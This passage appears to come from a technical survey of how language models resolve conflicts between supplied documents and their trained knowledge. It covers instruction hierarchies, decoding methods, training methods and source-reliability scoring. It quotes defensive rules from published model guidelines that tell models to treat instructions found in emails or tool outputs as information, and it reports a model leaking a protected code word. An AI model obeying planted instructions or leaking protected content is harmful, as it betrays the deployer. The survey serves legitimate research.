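Numerical data seem to be harder to suppress than facts that have changed. Gao and colleagues describe experiments in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, even when identifying details were hidden or it was told to respect a historical boundary. The difference from the 82.5% success on direct questions may come from the kind of answer required. A model asked who is president can name the previous one, but an inflation figure for a particular month has no earlier value to give instead, so a model that obeys the instruction has to decline to answer.

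A forecaster also cannot easily check whether the instruction worked, since a model may have learned a fact even if it doesn't state it. According to *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), an anonymised description may still contain clues to the episode, and comparing forecasts from before and after the training cutoff is inconclusive because market conditions also differ between the two periods. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore tests models only on economic figures that nobody has published yet.

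### Prompted facts under challenge

A prompt can also state the new fact directly instead of telling the model to discard old ones. Slocum and colleagues compared this method with training, using 24 false facts. For each fact, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then used the one that worked best. With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B applied most of the facts even to problems several steps removed from them. For the false baking temperature, one such problem was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

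Models therefore took into account the consequences of prompted facts, but mostly failed to do so for prompted cutoffs. This is probably because Slocum and colleagues used detailed descriptions of each false fact, including its background and implications, whereas a cutoff instruction gives only a date.

The prompted facts were much less stable than the trained ones. The model often gave up the prompted facts when a second model argued against them over four turns. It also recanted when instructed to answer from common sense and first principles. The researchers could still use the model's internal activity to distinguish the prompted falsehoods from statements it had learned as true.

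Giving up a false claim under pressure is good behaviour, and telling a model to answer from common sense is practically asking it to rely on its memory. A deployer's concern is that the model may treat a true update the same way. If the prompt names a new president whom the training data never mentioned, and a user insists that the old one is still in office, the model's memory supports the user. Slocum's team tested only false facts, so their results don't show how often a model would keep accepting a true one when faced with the same argument.

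### What an instruction does to the odds

An instruction reaches the network as tokens in the context, just like the documents it refers to. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to follow it, and its effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to such text. As a rough approximation, we can treat the instruction as another factor that multiplies the odds on the new answer. For example, the document and the instruction together might multiply those odds by 20.

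| Odds on the old answer from memory | Odds after the document and instruction, old : new | Probability of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 9 : 20 | 69% |
| 99 : 1 | 99 : 20 | 17% |
| 999 : 1 | 999 : 20 | 2% |

The same instruction overrides weak memories but not strong ones. A more forceful instruction, with a factor of 10,000, would override even the strongest of these memories, but like any fixed rule, it would do so even when the document was wrong.

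The results for famous and obscure facts partly fit this account. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, DeepSeek followed the false sentence for 76% of the least viewed subjects and 39% of the most viewed, while Llama did so for 56% and 27%. But when the same models were told to use only the document, they followed it nearly every time, even on famous facts. Evidently an instruction can also act more like a switch, as Minder and colleagues' steering direction suggests, but it is hard to predict when it will.

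Instructions also fail because they rarely mention every belief that depends on the old fact. A cutoff of 2018 implies that the model should set aside the pandemic and its effects, such as the delay of the Olympics and changes in office rents, but the prompt contains only the year, so the model has to work out the rest as it answers. Training reinforced each of these effects separately from the pandemic. For example, many pages in the training data gave 2021 as the year of the Tokyo Games without explaining why.

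The same difficulty arises with ordinary updates. If a prompt states that a company has a new chief executive, the model may name her correctly when asked who runs the company, but may still use her predecessor's career and opinions when asked to write a speech by the chief executive. A deployer who tests only the direct question would miss this error.

A model must also judge whether an instruction applies to the case at hand. To follow "Prefer newer information", it must work out which text is newer, whether both texts concern the same thing, and whether the newer one is a report or fiction. The version of Gemini that dismissed search results from after its training as satire could have followed this instruction and still ignored the results, because it didn't class them as information. The memory-first rule that Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. It instructs the model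 to consult the documents when it is uncertain, so it works only if the model can tell in advance when its own answer would be wrong.

### Training models to rank instructions

In addition to writing instructions, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. The usual order puts the system message first, then the user, then earlier conversation, and tool output last.

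Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to rank instructions by the message they appear in, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). When instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated any instruction inside a web page or tool result as one to ignore. A model trained this way learns which messages to obey, but the examples don't teach it which messages are accurate.

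*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines how newer models fail at this. A model has to notice the relevant instructions, work out which one prevails, and write a response that complies. A failure at any of these stages can produce the same wrong output. The researchers took conflicts from an existing benchmark, IHEval, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting request. The main test used rules that a program could check, such as writing in capitals or using a fixed number of bullet points. When a model broke the rule, another model read its written reasoning to find the first stage that had failed.

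Failures generally increased with distance. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the cause also changed. With no exchanges between the two instructions, the model mostly identified both and chose the wrong one, but as more text separated them, it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed at the last stage in tests about protected information. In one such failure, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing a code word, but the model then included the word in a pseudocode version of its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect everything the network computes, so the diagnosis of individual cases is uncertain.

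A separate test with Gemma 4 31B shows how much distance from an instruction can matter. The system message ended with several rules, including one to respond only in English, and the user later asked for a translation into French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every length, so it could still find the rule in the prompt even when it didn't apply it while writing.

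This suggests checking for violations as a separate step. A fixed reminder after the user's message prevented many failures on the simple rules, although it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse at protecting information. Having the model review its own draft against the higher-ranked instructions, and rewrite it if necessary, was more effective. This reduced violations of the simple rules by 81% to 99% in three models, but raised the median response time by 48%. A check that ran in parallel with the response and looked only at the input raised the median response time by 17%, but it could not catch a response that broke a rule the model had understood.

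A deployer could use the same method to check whether a draft relied on the supplied document. That would be harder than counting bullet points, because a correct answer may look the same whether it came from memory or from the document. Sun's experience with GPT-4o as a grader is another reason for caution, since the reviewing model has its own memory of the facts.

### Authority and accuracy

Even if a model applied the hierarchy perfectly, the hierarchy would not determine which information the model should treat as true. Kariyappa and Suh make this explicit by dividing each message into an instruction component and a data component. The hierarchy removes an instruction if a higher-ranked message conflicts with it, but leaves the data unchanged.

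Whether text counts as information or a request for action depends on the task. Suppose an email in the user's inbox asks when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model only needs to report the question. If the user wants the model to reply to the emails, the question becomes a request for action, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details. In both cases, the hierarchy determines what the model may do about the email but does not establish whether the sender is who they claim to be.

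The source with more authority can be the less reliable one. Suppose a user remembers a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg, but a tool returns 20 mg from an official database. The user outranks the tool because the user decides what the model should work on, but the database is much more likely to be right about the dose. The user's rank is a reason for the model to answer the question, but it doesn't make the user's figure more credible. In the tests of 27 models described earlier, most gave documents slightly more influence than users, so they did not weigh claims in the order of the hierarchy. It is unclear how many of those models had been trained to follow the hierarchy.

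A developer or deployer can put a rule about evidence in the system message, for example that the company's database overrides anything a user states. The instruction hierarchy then helps keep users from cancelling the rule, but it doesn't improve the rule. If the database is out of date, the model will more consistently favor the outdated entry over a user's correction.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidelines for how their models should treat such inputs. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool outputs, quoted text and file attachments no authority by default. Any instructions in them count as information, which the model may consider but does not have to obey. This rule protects against web pages that try to take control of the model, but it does not specify how much the model should believe a page that merely states something false.

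Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not follow them just because they are there. The constitution also says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

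Anthropic's guidance is closer to what the odds formula requires, because it distinguishes sources by how often they are right as well as by their role in the conversation. But, like other rankings, it doesn't specify how much more a compiler's error message should count than an unreliable website. To apply it, the model must also recognise an unreliable website, often from a short extract.

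## Training and decoding methods that change the balance

When an instruction is not enough, developers can change decoding, the step in which a program picks each token from the probabilities the model computes, or they can train the model further so that it treats documents differently.

Training and decoding methods both need a test like ClashEval's, which separately measures the model's accuracy when only the document is right and when only the model's memory is right.

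### Context-aware decoding

To make models pay more attention to documents, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding. For each token, the program runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and scores every candidate:

score = p(with)^(1 + a) / p(without)^a

It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

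Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05 without the document. With the document, which supports B, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. At a = 0.5, A scores 0.6^1.5 / 0.95^0.5 = 0.48 and B scores 0.4^1.5 / 0.05^0.5 = 1.13, which gives B a probability of about 0.70 after normalization. B becomes more likely than A once a exceeds about 0.16, and its probability reaches 0.89 at a = 1.

In the odds formula, the document moved the odds from 19:1 to 3:2, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 12.7. Context-aware decoding raises that ratio to the power 1 + a. At a = 0.5 it becomes about 45, as if a source that is right 93% of the time were right 98% of the time. The increase is the same whether or not B is true, so if the document is false, a model that would probably have answered correctly now probably won't.

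Context-aware decoding can do more harm if the model already gives its memory too little weight, as in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments. If the prior from memory has exponent g, decoding with strength a changes the exponent to g(1 + a) − a. With g = 0.4 and a = 1, the new exponent is −0.2, so the more strongly the model's memory favors an answer, the less likely the model is to give it.

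Shi and colleagues used a = 1 on Longpre's passages with swapped names. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 XXL, which had already learned to answer questions from passages, gained only 4 points on the swapped passages and lost 3 on the unaltered ones. Because the swapped names are false, the answers that make up LLaMA's 37.7% were false too. The researchers counted them as successes because they wanted models to follow trustworthy documents over memory.

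### Adapting the strength to the conflict

Later methods try to strongly amplify the document's influence only where it disagrees with the model's memory. *AdaCAD* (2024) recalculates *a* for every token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no possible token in common. In the example above it is about 0.14, and using that value for *a* raises B only to 0.49. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduces COIECD, which looks for conflicting tokens using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. *CoCoA* (2025) combines several such signals and aims to amplify only trustworthy documents.

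A divergence stays the same if the two sets of probabilities change places, so it can indicate that the document and memory disagree, but not which of them is right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a version of this point and test it on GRACE, a set of questions that come with small networks of facts from Wikidata. For each question they kept one correct network and made another in which the facts leading to the answer pointed to a wrong one. On the wrong networks, AdaCAD's average *a* for Llama-3.1-8B was almost the same when the model knew the answer (0.375) as when it didn't (0.367). The average was also somewhat higher for wrong networks than for right ones, presumably because wrong facts contradict a model's memory more often, so AdaCAD pushed the model harder towards the wrong networks.

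In 267 cases, the supplied facts were wrong and the model had answered correctly without them. Given these facts, the model answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It answered correctly 11–13% of the time under all three, so context-aware decoding and AdaCAD mostly turned abstentions into errors. But when the facts were correct, AdaCAD did better than any other method in the study.

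Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared more of these methods in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They first asked each model about every fact in three different wordings, without a document, and kept only the facts that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then supplied a correct document where the model had been wrong and a false one where it had been right, with 400 questions in each group. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one for two pretrained models. The equal mix is the average of the two groups.

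| Decoding method | Llama 3 8B, only document right | Llama 3 8B, only memory right | Llama 3 8B, equal mix | Qwen2.5-7B, only document right | Qwen2.5-7B, only memory right | Qwen2.5-7B, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 32.0% | 89.5% | 1.0% | 45.3% |
| Context-aware decoding | 21.8% | 0.8% | 11.3% | 25.8% | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| COIECD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 16.0% | 65.8% | 0.5% | 33.1% |
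| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 27.4% | 81.3% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
| CoCoA | 31.3% | 1.0% | 16.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0% | 33.3% | 54.1% | 85.8% | 15.8% | 50.8% |

On the equal mix, the four older methods score well below the 50% that always copying the document would give, and they lose accuracy even when the document is right. Much of this loss comes from badly worded answers, because the formula exaggerates every difference between the two runs, including small differences in when to stop writing. Llama 3 copied whole sentences from the document, while Qwen2.5 stopped early and wrote "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". Jiang and colleagues accepted only exact matches, whereas Pham Van and Tran extracted the short answer from a long one, which may be why AdaCAD did so well on correct documents in their test.

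The last row is Jiang and colleagues' own method. It scores each token as

p(with)^τ × p(without)^(1 − τ)

Context-aware decoding is the case τ = 1 + a. Adaptive Regime Routing can also choose a τ below 1, which moves the answer back towards memory. It compares the model's highest token probability with and without the document. If the document raises this probability, τ is 1 plus the divergence, and otherwise 1 minus the divergence. In the worked example, the document lowered the highest probability from 0.95 to 0.6, so τ is about 0.86 and B falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

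This rule treats confidence as a sign of reliability, but a false document that states its claim plainly can also make a model confident. Qwen2.5-7B answered 74% of the questions in the "only memory right" group correctly without any document, and 16% with a false document and the new rule. The rule recovers some of the accuracy lost to the false document, but less than half.

None of these methods requires training, but all of them run the model twice per token and need access to its output probabilities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out commercial services that return only text.

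### Training that rewards following

Training can shift a model towards documents without a second run. In the simplest version, the developer alters the answer in a document, uses the altered answer as the target, and minimises

loss = −log p(document's answer | question, document)

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that Daliang Li and others used counterfactual and irrelevant documents in 2023 to train a model to put its context first. The loss rewards agreement with the document whether or not the document is true. DisentQA, also from 2023, trained a model to give two answers, one from the document and one from memory. Pham Van and Tran point out that it does not choose between them.

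A model could also lower this loss by memorising the false answers, which would damage what it already knows. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* by training four versions of a model, on true or false answers and with or without a document containing them. The version trained on false answers without documents memorised many of those answers and forgot more of the original facts than the version that had the documents in its prompt. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which training changed the weights less when the prompt already contained the claim.

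Their main experiment used ordinary documents. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 29,000 examples, either with relevant text next to the sentences it supported or without it. Only the response counted towards the loss. When given documents at test time, the models trained with supporting text were 5.5 points more accurate on average across 11 datasets. A model trained this way directed most attention to the document for 60.6% of the tokens in its answer, compared with 23.6% for a model trained without supporting text. But when there was no document, the models trained with supporting text did worse than those trained without it. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to depend on supplied text and stored less of the training material in their weights.

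The largest gains, 12 to 21 points, came on a benchmark of counterfactual documents, where answers are scored as correct if they match the document. Many of the same answers would be wrong on a test of factual accuracy. The study therefore shows that the training makes models follow documents, but not that it makes them better at choosing between a document and memory.

Lee and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of example, and about half of each gave the best balance for a single model. Using two separate models worked better still. Questions that came with a document went to the model trained with documents, and the rest went to the other model. This rule checks only whether a document is present, so a question with a false document goes to the model that is more likely to repeat it.

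### Training on credibility labels

The distillation described earlier trained a model to ignore copies while preserving its existing preferences between sources. Pan and colleagues' credibility-aware generation instead trains a model to weigh each document by a label of high, medium or low credibility. As with the instruction hierarchy, the ranking comes from outside the model, but it applies to evidence rather than instructions.

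The researchers started with existing sets of questions and answers. A retriever, the program that matches documents to a question, scored each document or sentence, and the researchers turned the scores into the three labels. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation that referred to both the content and credibility of the documents. These explanations replaced the original answers as training targets. The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, although the sets listed in its appendix add up to 27,440. The researchers trained LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral-7B for three passes over the training set.

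One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with one real article and up to three fake ones written by language models. With three fake articles, Mistral-7B-Instruct chose the right option 20.4% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. Adding the labels to its prompt raised this to 31.5%. A Mistral model with the new training reached 61.3%. The training data contained no labels based on dates or sources, so the model had learned to use the labels regardless of what they were based on.

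In training, however, the labels measured only how well a text matched the question. An article that gives the wrong opening date for a bridge matches the question "When did the bridge open?" perfectly, so it would be labelled "high". Relevance is useful for deciding which documents to read and for filtering out irrelevant text, but it is not source reliability in the sense used in the odds formula. From Pan and colleagues' training set, the models learned that a text labelled "high credibility" probably contains the answer, which is true of relevant text in a collection with few errors.

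For the tests, they added dates and sources:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is relevance from 1 to 3, T is the age of the document when the question is asked, and S is the reliability of its source, also from 1 to 3. The brackets round down. A highly relevant article that is 40 days old, on a subject where news stays current for 30 days, falls from 3 to 2. If its source is rated 3, the label is "medium". This is closer to credibility, but relevance still sets the upper limit. The researchers also assigned S by hand, giving high ratings to articles from reputable news sites and low ratings to machine-written ones, so the test did not require anyone to estimate reliability from a track record.

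Relevance may have distorted the labels. When the researchers removed every document with a low label from the news test, ChatGPT answered only 29.1% of the questions correctly. The task should have been easy if only the real article remained. A language model had written the fake articles to support a particular wrong answer, so they may have matched the questions better than the real article did, which would have lowered the real article's label.

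When the researchers used better labels, giving "high" only to the text that supported the correct answer, the 7B model's average accuracy on three other datasets rose by 14.4 points. These labels also tell the model where the answer is, so the gain is an upper limit on what a real scoring system could achieve. The paper does not report accuracy separately for cases where a highly rated document is wrong, and a model trained to trust that rating could do badly on them.

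### Training that rewards the right answer

Developers don't need a label if they can reward the correct answer directly, whether it comes from the documents or from the model's memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this goal situated faithfulness and measure it as the average of two accuracies, one with correct documents and one with false ones. A false document cannot supply a fact the model lacks, so the model's accuracy with false documents can be no higher than its accuracy without documents. A model that knows 40% of the answers can therefore score at most (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%.

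The tests paired each question with a correct text and a false one. GPT-4o wrote most of the false texts, but one dataset used real mistakes from Reddit posts. Telling the models that the text might be wrong and letting them weigh the two answers raised the average score by 17.8 points for GPT-4o mini and 24.2 for GPT-4o, compared with telling them to use the text. For Llama-3-8B, a fixed rule that compared measures of confidence worked better than letting the model reason.

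Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B to reason about whether to trust its own answer or a supplied text. When the model's answer was wrong, they gave it a correct text and asked it to explain why the text was right. They used this explanation as the preferred response. For the rejected response, they told the model, falsely, that its answer was right and the text wrong, and asked it to explain why. When the model's answer was right, the preferred response defended that answer and the rejected one defended the text. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and added a loss term that rewarded the preferred responses themselves. Performance rose by 8.9% on average, and it also improved on datasets not used in training.

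The method needs questions with known answers, and the trained model has to write out its reasoning each time. The preferred explanations came from a model that had been told which side to defend, so they may contain good reasons for the choice or merely plausible ones. The improvement on new datasets suggests that the trained model learned something about when to rely on its own answer, but the average improvement doesn't show whether the reasons it states are the ones that determine its choice.

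Reinforcement learning avoids writing explanations altogether, because it rewards answers the model produces itself. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method called Knowledgeable-R1, which trains three behaviours in one model:

| Prompt | Answer that training evaluates |
|---|---|
| Question only | An answer from memory |
| Question and document | An answer written with the document |
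| Question and document | The answer the model gave from memory |

The reward is whether the answer is correct. In the third case, the model does not write anything new. Training takes an answer it gave without the document and, if that answer was better than the others, makes it more probable when the document is present. The comparison uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

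Suppose the document is misleading, and only one of four answers written with it is right, while all four answers from memory are right. The average reward is 0.625. Each answer from memory gets an advantage of about 0.8, and each wrong answer gets about −1.3. Training therefore moves the model towards what it remembered, even though the misleading document is in the prompt. If the document is right and memory is wrong, the signs reverse. The researchers also compare the answers written with the document with each other and give each a second advantage, because they expect documents to be more up to date. This could stop the model from using memory at all, so they reduce the penalty on answers from memory that turn out worse.

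When given misleading documents from one benchmark, the trained model answered 37.3% of questions correctly. Before training, it scored 8.1% with the documents and 25.8% without them. Standard reinforcement learning, which trained only on answers written with documents, reached 19.7%. The abstract reports no loss when documents were entirely correct, so by the two-sided test this is among the more promising results. But because the trained model also beat the untrained model's score without documents, training must have improved its recall or reasoning as well as its resistance to misleading documents, and the comparison does not separate these effects. The experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights and eight H100 graphics processors.

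### The share of documents that are right

A method that passes the two-sided test on an equal mix of correct and false documents can still work badly in a particular deployment. If 95% of a company's documents are correct, a model trained on a set with many false ones will probably reject too many of the correct ones.

Pham Van and Tran make this precise. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with nothing for abstaining. If a method takes no account of how often the documents are right, its score for a share f of right documents is

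f × (score with right documents) + (1 − f) × (score with wrong documents)

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the document typically scored about 70 when it was right and −64 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. Methods that follow the document are therefore better only if the fraction of documents that are right, f, is above about 65%. Each method's score is linear in f, and a system that knows f can always at least match the best of these methods by changing its behaviour as f changes.

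They built a system that takes this share as a setting, π. The language model first lists facts about the question from its training, once in the ordinary way and five times with some randomness, because facts it has learned are more likely than guesses to recur across the lists. A small trained network estimates how likely each listed fact is to be true. The language model is then given the document along with these facts, and it outputs both the document's answer and its own. A classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, and the system outputs the most probable one only if its probability exceeds 50%.

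The system uses the deployer's setting, π, at this last step. A quarter of the documents in the classifier's training data were right, which is odds of 1:3. If the deployer sets π to 90%, or 9:1, the system multiplies the odds on every answer taken from the document by 27. This would raise the probability of such an answer from 20% to 87%, for example.

When the researchers set π to the true share of correct documents on GRACE, the system with Qwen beat the best competing method by 25.8 points if a quarter of the documents were correct, and by 21.3 points if half were. As the share approached 100%, the advantage disappeared, because following the document was already the best choice. The system took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, within the range of other methods that call the model several times.

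The system did worse on data it had not been designed for. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were altered, the version using Llama-3.1-8B scored −29.1. That was 15.7 points better than context-aware decoding and 21.3 better than AdaCAD, but a system that refused every question would have scored zero. The researchers had fixed π at 25% before the test, but only 11% of the documents were right. The classifier was also overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was usually wrong, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

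Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the most recent model in any of these experiments, and no one has published a comparable two-sided test of the training methods on the largest commercial models. A deployer would also have to estimate π, for instance by checking a sample of documents by hand. Even an accurate estimate is one number for the whole collection, so a drug database and an anonymous forum post would get the same adjustment, although the database is right far more often.

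## Scoring sources before the model reads them

The software around a model can score each source separately instead of relying on one estimate for a whole collection. It can then use the scores to decide which documents the model reads, or which answer to use when documents disagree. A deployer can do this even with a model available only through an online service.

### Fixed scores by type of source

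The simplest method is to choose the scores by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) gave peer-reviewed papers a reliability of 0.95, government documents 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. For each question, their program retrieved the 15 documents closest to it in meaning, re-ranked them by

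score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

and kept the top five. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.475, well ahead of an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

The researchers tried this with ten questions on 120 health documents. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but "relevant" meant only that a document matched the question's topic, not that it was true. They had also planted ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, which are a better test of whether re-ranking filters out falsehoods. The top five included an average of 1.6 planted documents before re-ranking and 1.4 afterwards. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

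Even this small improvement depended on documents being labelled honestly, because every planted document was labelled as a low-rated type. The researchers point out that anyone could avoid the penalty by labelling a false document as peer-reviewed. They also based the scores on general assumptions about health sources and did not check them against a record of accuracy. On four of the questions, the original scores raised the share of relevant documents from 50% to 80%, but a narrower range of scores raised it only to 55%.

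### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Truth discovery methods estimate how reliable sources are from where they agree and disagree. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) show in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* that the most common answer can be wrong. In their search results for the height of Mount Everest, the most common figure was 29,035 feet, but Wikipedia gave the correct one, 29,029. Truth discovery methods choose the answers with the most support, giving more weight to reliable sources, and then rescore each source by how often it gave the chosen answers. They repeat both steps until the results stop changing.

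In a small example from *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), three sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only source 1 is right about all five.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
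| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | University of Washington |

All sources start with equal weight. A majority vote gives the right employer for four of the researchers and a three-way tie for Carey. Source 1 scores 4 out of 4 against those four answers, source 2 scores 3 and source 3 scores 2. Source 1 therefore has the most weight in the next round, and its answer for Carey, UC Irvine, wins the tie. The scores become 5, 3 and 2 out of 5, and further rounds change none of the answers.

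By the odds formula, each vote should have a weight equal to the logarithm of the source's likelihood ratio. If there are two possible answers and the source is right with probability r, that weight is log(r/(1 − r)). With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The 90% source therefore outweighs five independent 60% sources that agree (2.03), but not six (2.43). A source with a perfect record would get infinite weight, so source 1's 4 out of 4 can't be used directly. Dong and colleagues instead average the estimated probabilities that a source's answers are true, which normally keeps its estimated accuracy below 100%.

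If there are n equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes log(n × r/(1 − r)). With nine wrong answers, the 90% source has a weight of 4.39 and each 60% source has 2.60, so two 60% sources that agree outweigh the 90% source. Sources that err independently would seldom choose the same wrong answer out of nine, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

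In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion statements that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers estimated the two error rates separately to avoid marking a site down for false statements it didn't contain.

"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimated the reliability of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked by hand 100 of the sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled statements were trivial, off-topic or wrongly extracted, and none failed for inaccuracy. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 gossip sites the researchers examined, 14 were in the top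 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for reliability.

### Weighted votes in retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) brought this approach to language models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has the model answer from that source's documents alone, or reply "I don't know". A second program discards answers that the documents don't support, and a third groups answers with the same meaning. The system then chooses among the groups by weighted vote.

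RA-RAG first sets the weights using questions whose answers nobody has checked. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the system takes a weighted vote among the sources' answers. It then estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that matched the winning answer, excluding "I don't know" responses. With N sources, the new weight is N × w − 1, and the system repeats the process with the new weights.

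The main tests used artificial sources. Each source had documents on 60% of the questions. Reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The researchers used 200 questions to estimate the weights and another 1,400 to test the system. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, as the number of unreliable sources increased. Without documents, the model scored 25.3%.

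| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG could identify two reliable sources among seven unreliable ones because each unreliable source chose at random from nine wrong answers. The unreliable sources therefore seldom agreed with each other, while the reliable ones usually did. The experiment didn't test what would happen if all seven promoted the same wrong answer, in which case they would have won the first vote and received high scores for it.

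The weights also suit these questions better than others. With nine sources, a 90% source gets a weight of 7.1 and a 60% source gets 4.4, so two 60% sources outvote one 90% source. That result is correct when there are nine wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, however, the odds favour the 90% source by 4:1, so the same weights would lead to the less likely answer.

Asking the model about every source takes many calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down the list, and stops when four sources have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this reduced calls to GPT-4o mini from 1,000 per question to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

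Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, using GPT-4o mini to check their claims against Google News results. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to human fact-checkers. This is encouraging, but the search results may have included the fact-checkers' own articles, which would have given the system some of the answers. The researchers did not test whether these scores improved a model's answers.

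A more recent system, TrustPropRAG, replaces the vote with a network of documents. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) link documents that come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. Each document gets a trust score t between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the scores that minimise the sum of three kinds of penalty:

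- w × (t₁ − t₂)² for each pair that should have similar scores
- w × (t₁ + t₂ − 1)² for each pair that contradict each other
- (t − feedback)² for each document that users have marked as reliable (close to 1) or unreliable (close to 0)

Here w is the program's confidence in the link. If two documents contradict each other and there is no feedback, scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 1, so the network alone can't determine which document to trust. Feedback on one of them shows which to trust, and the links carry its effect to other documents.

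With feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the dataset and search method. The answers were 3 to 11 points more accurate than with the best competing method. The competing methods received no feedback, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. In one comparison, accuracy was 31% with ordinary retrieval, 36% when the program applied feedback only to the marked documents, and 49% when it spread the feedback through the network.

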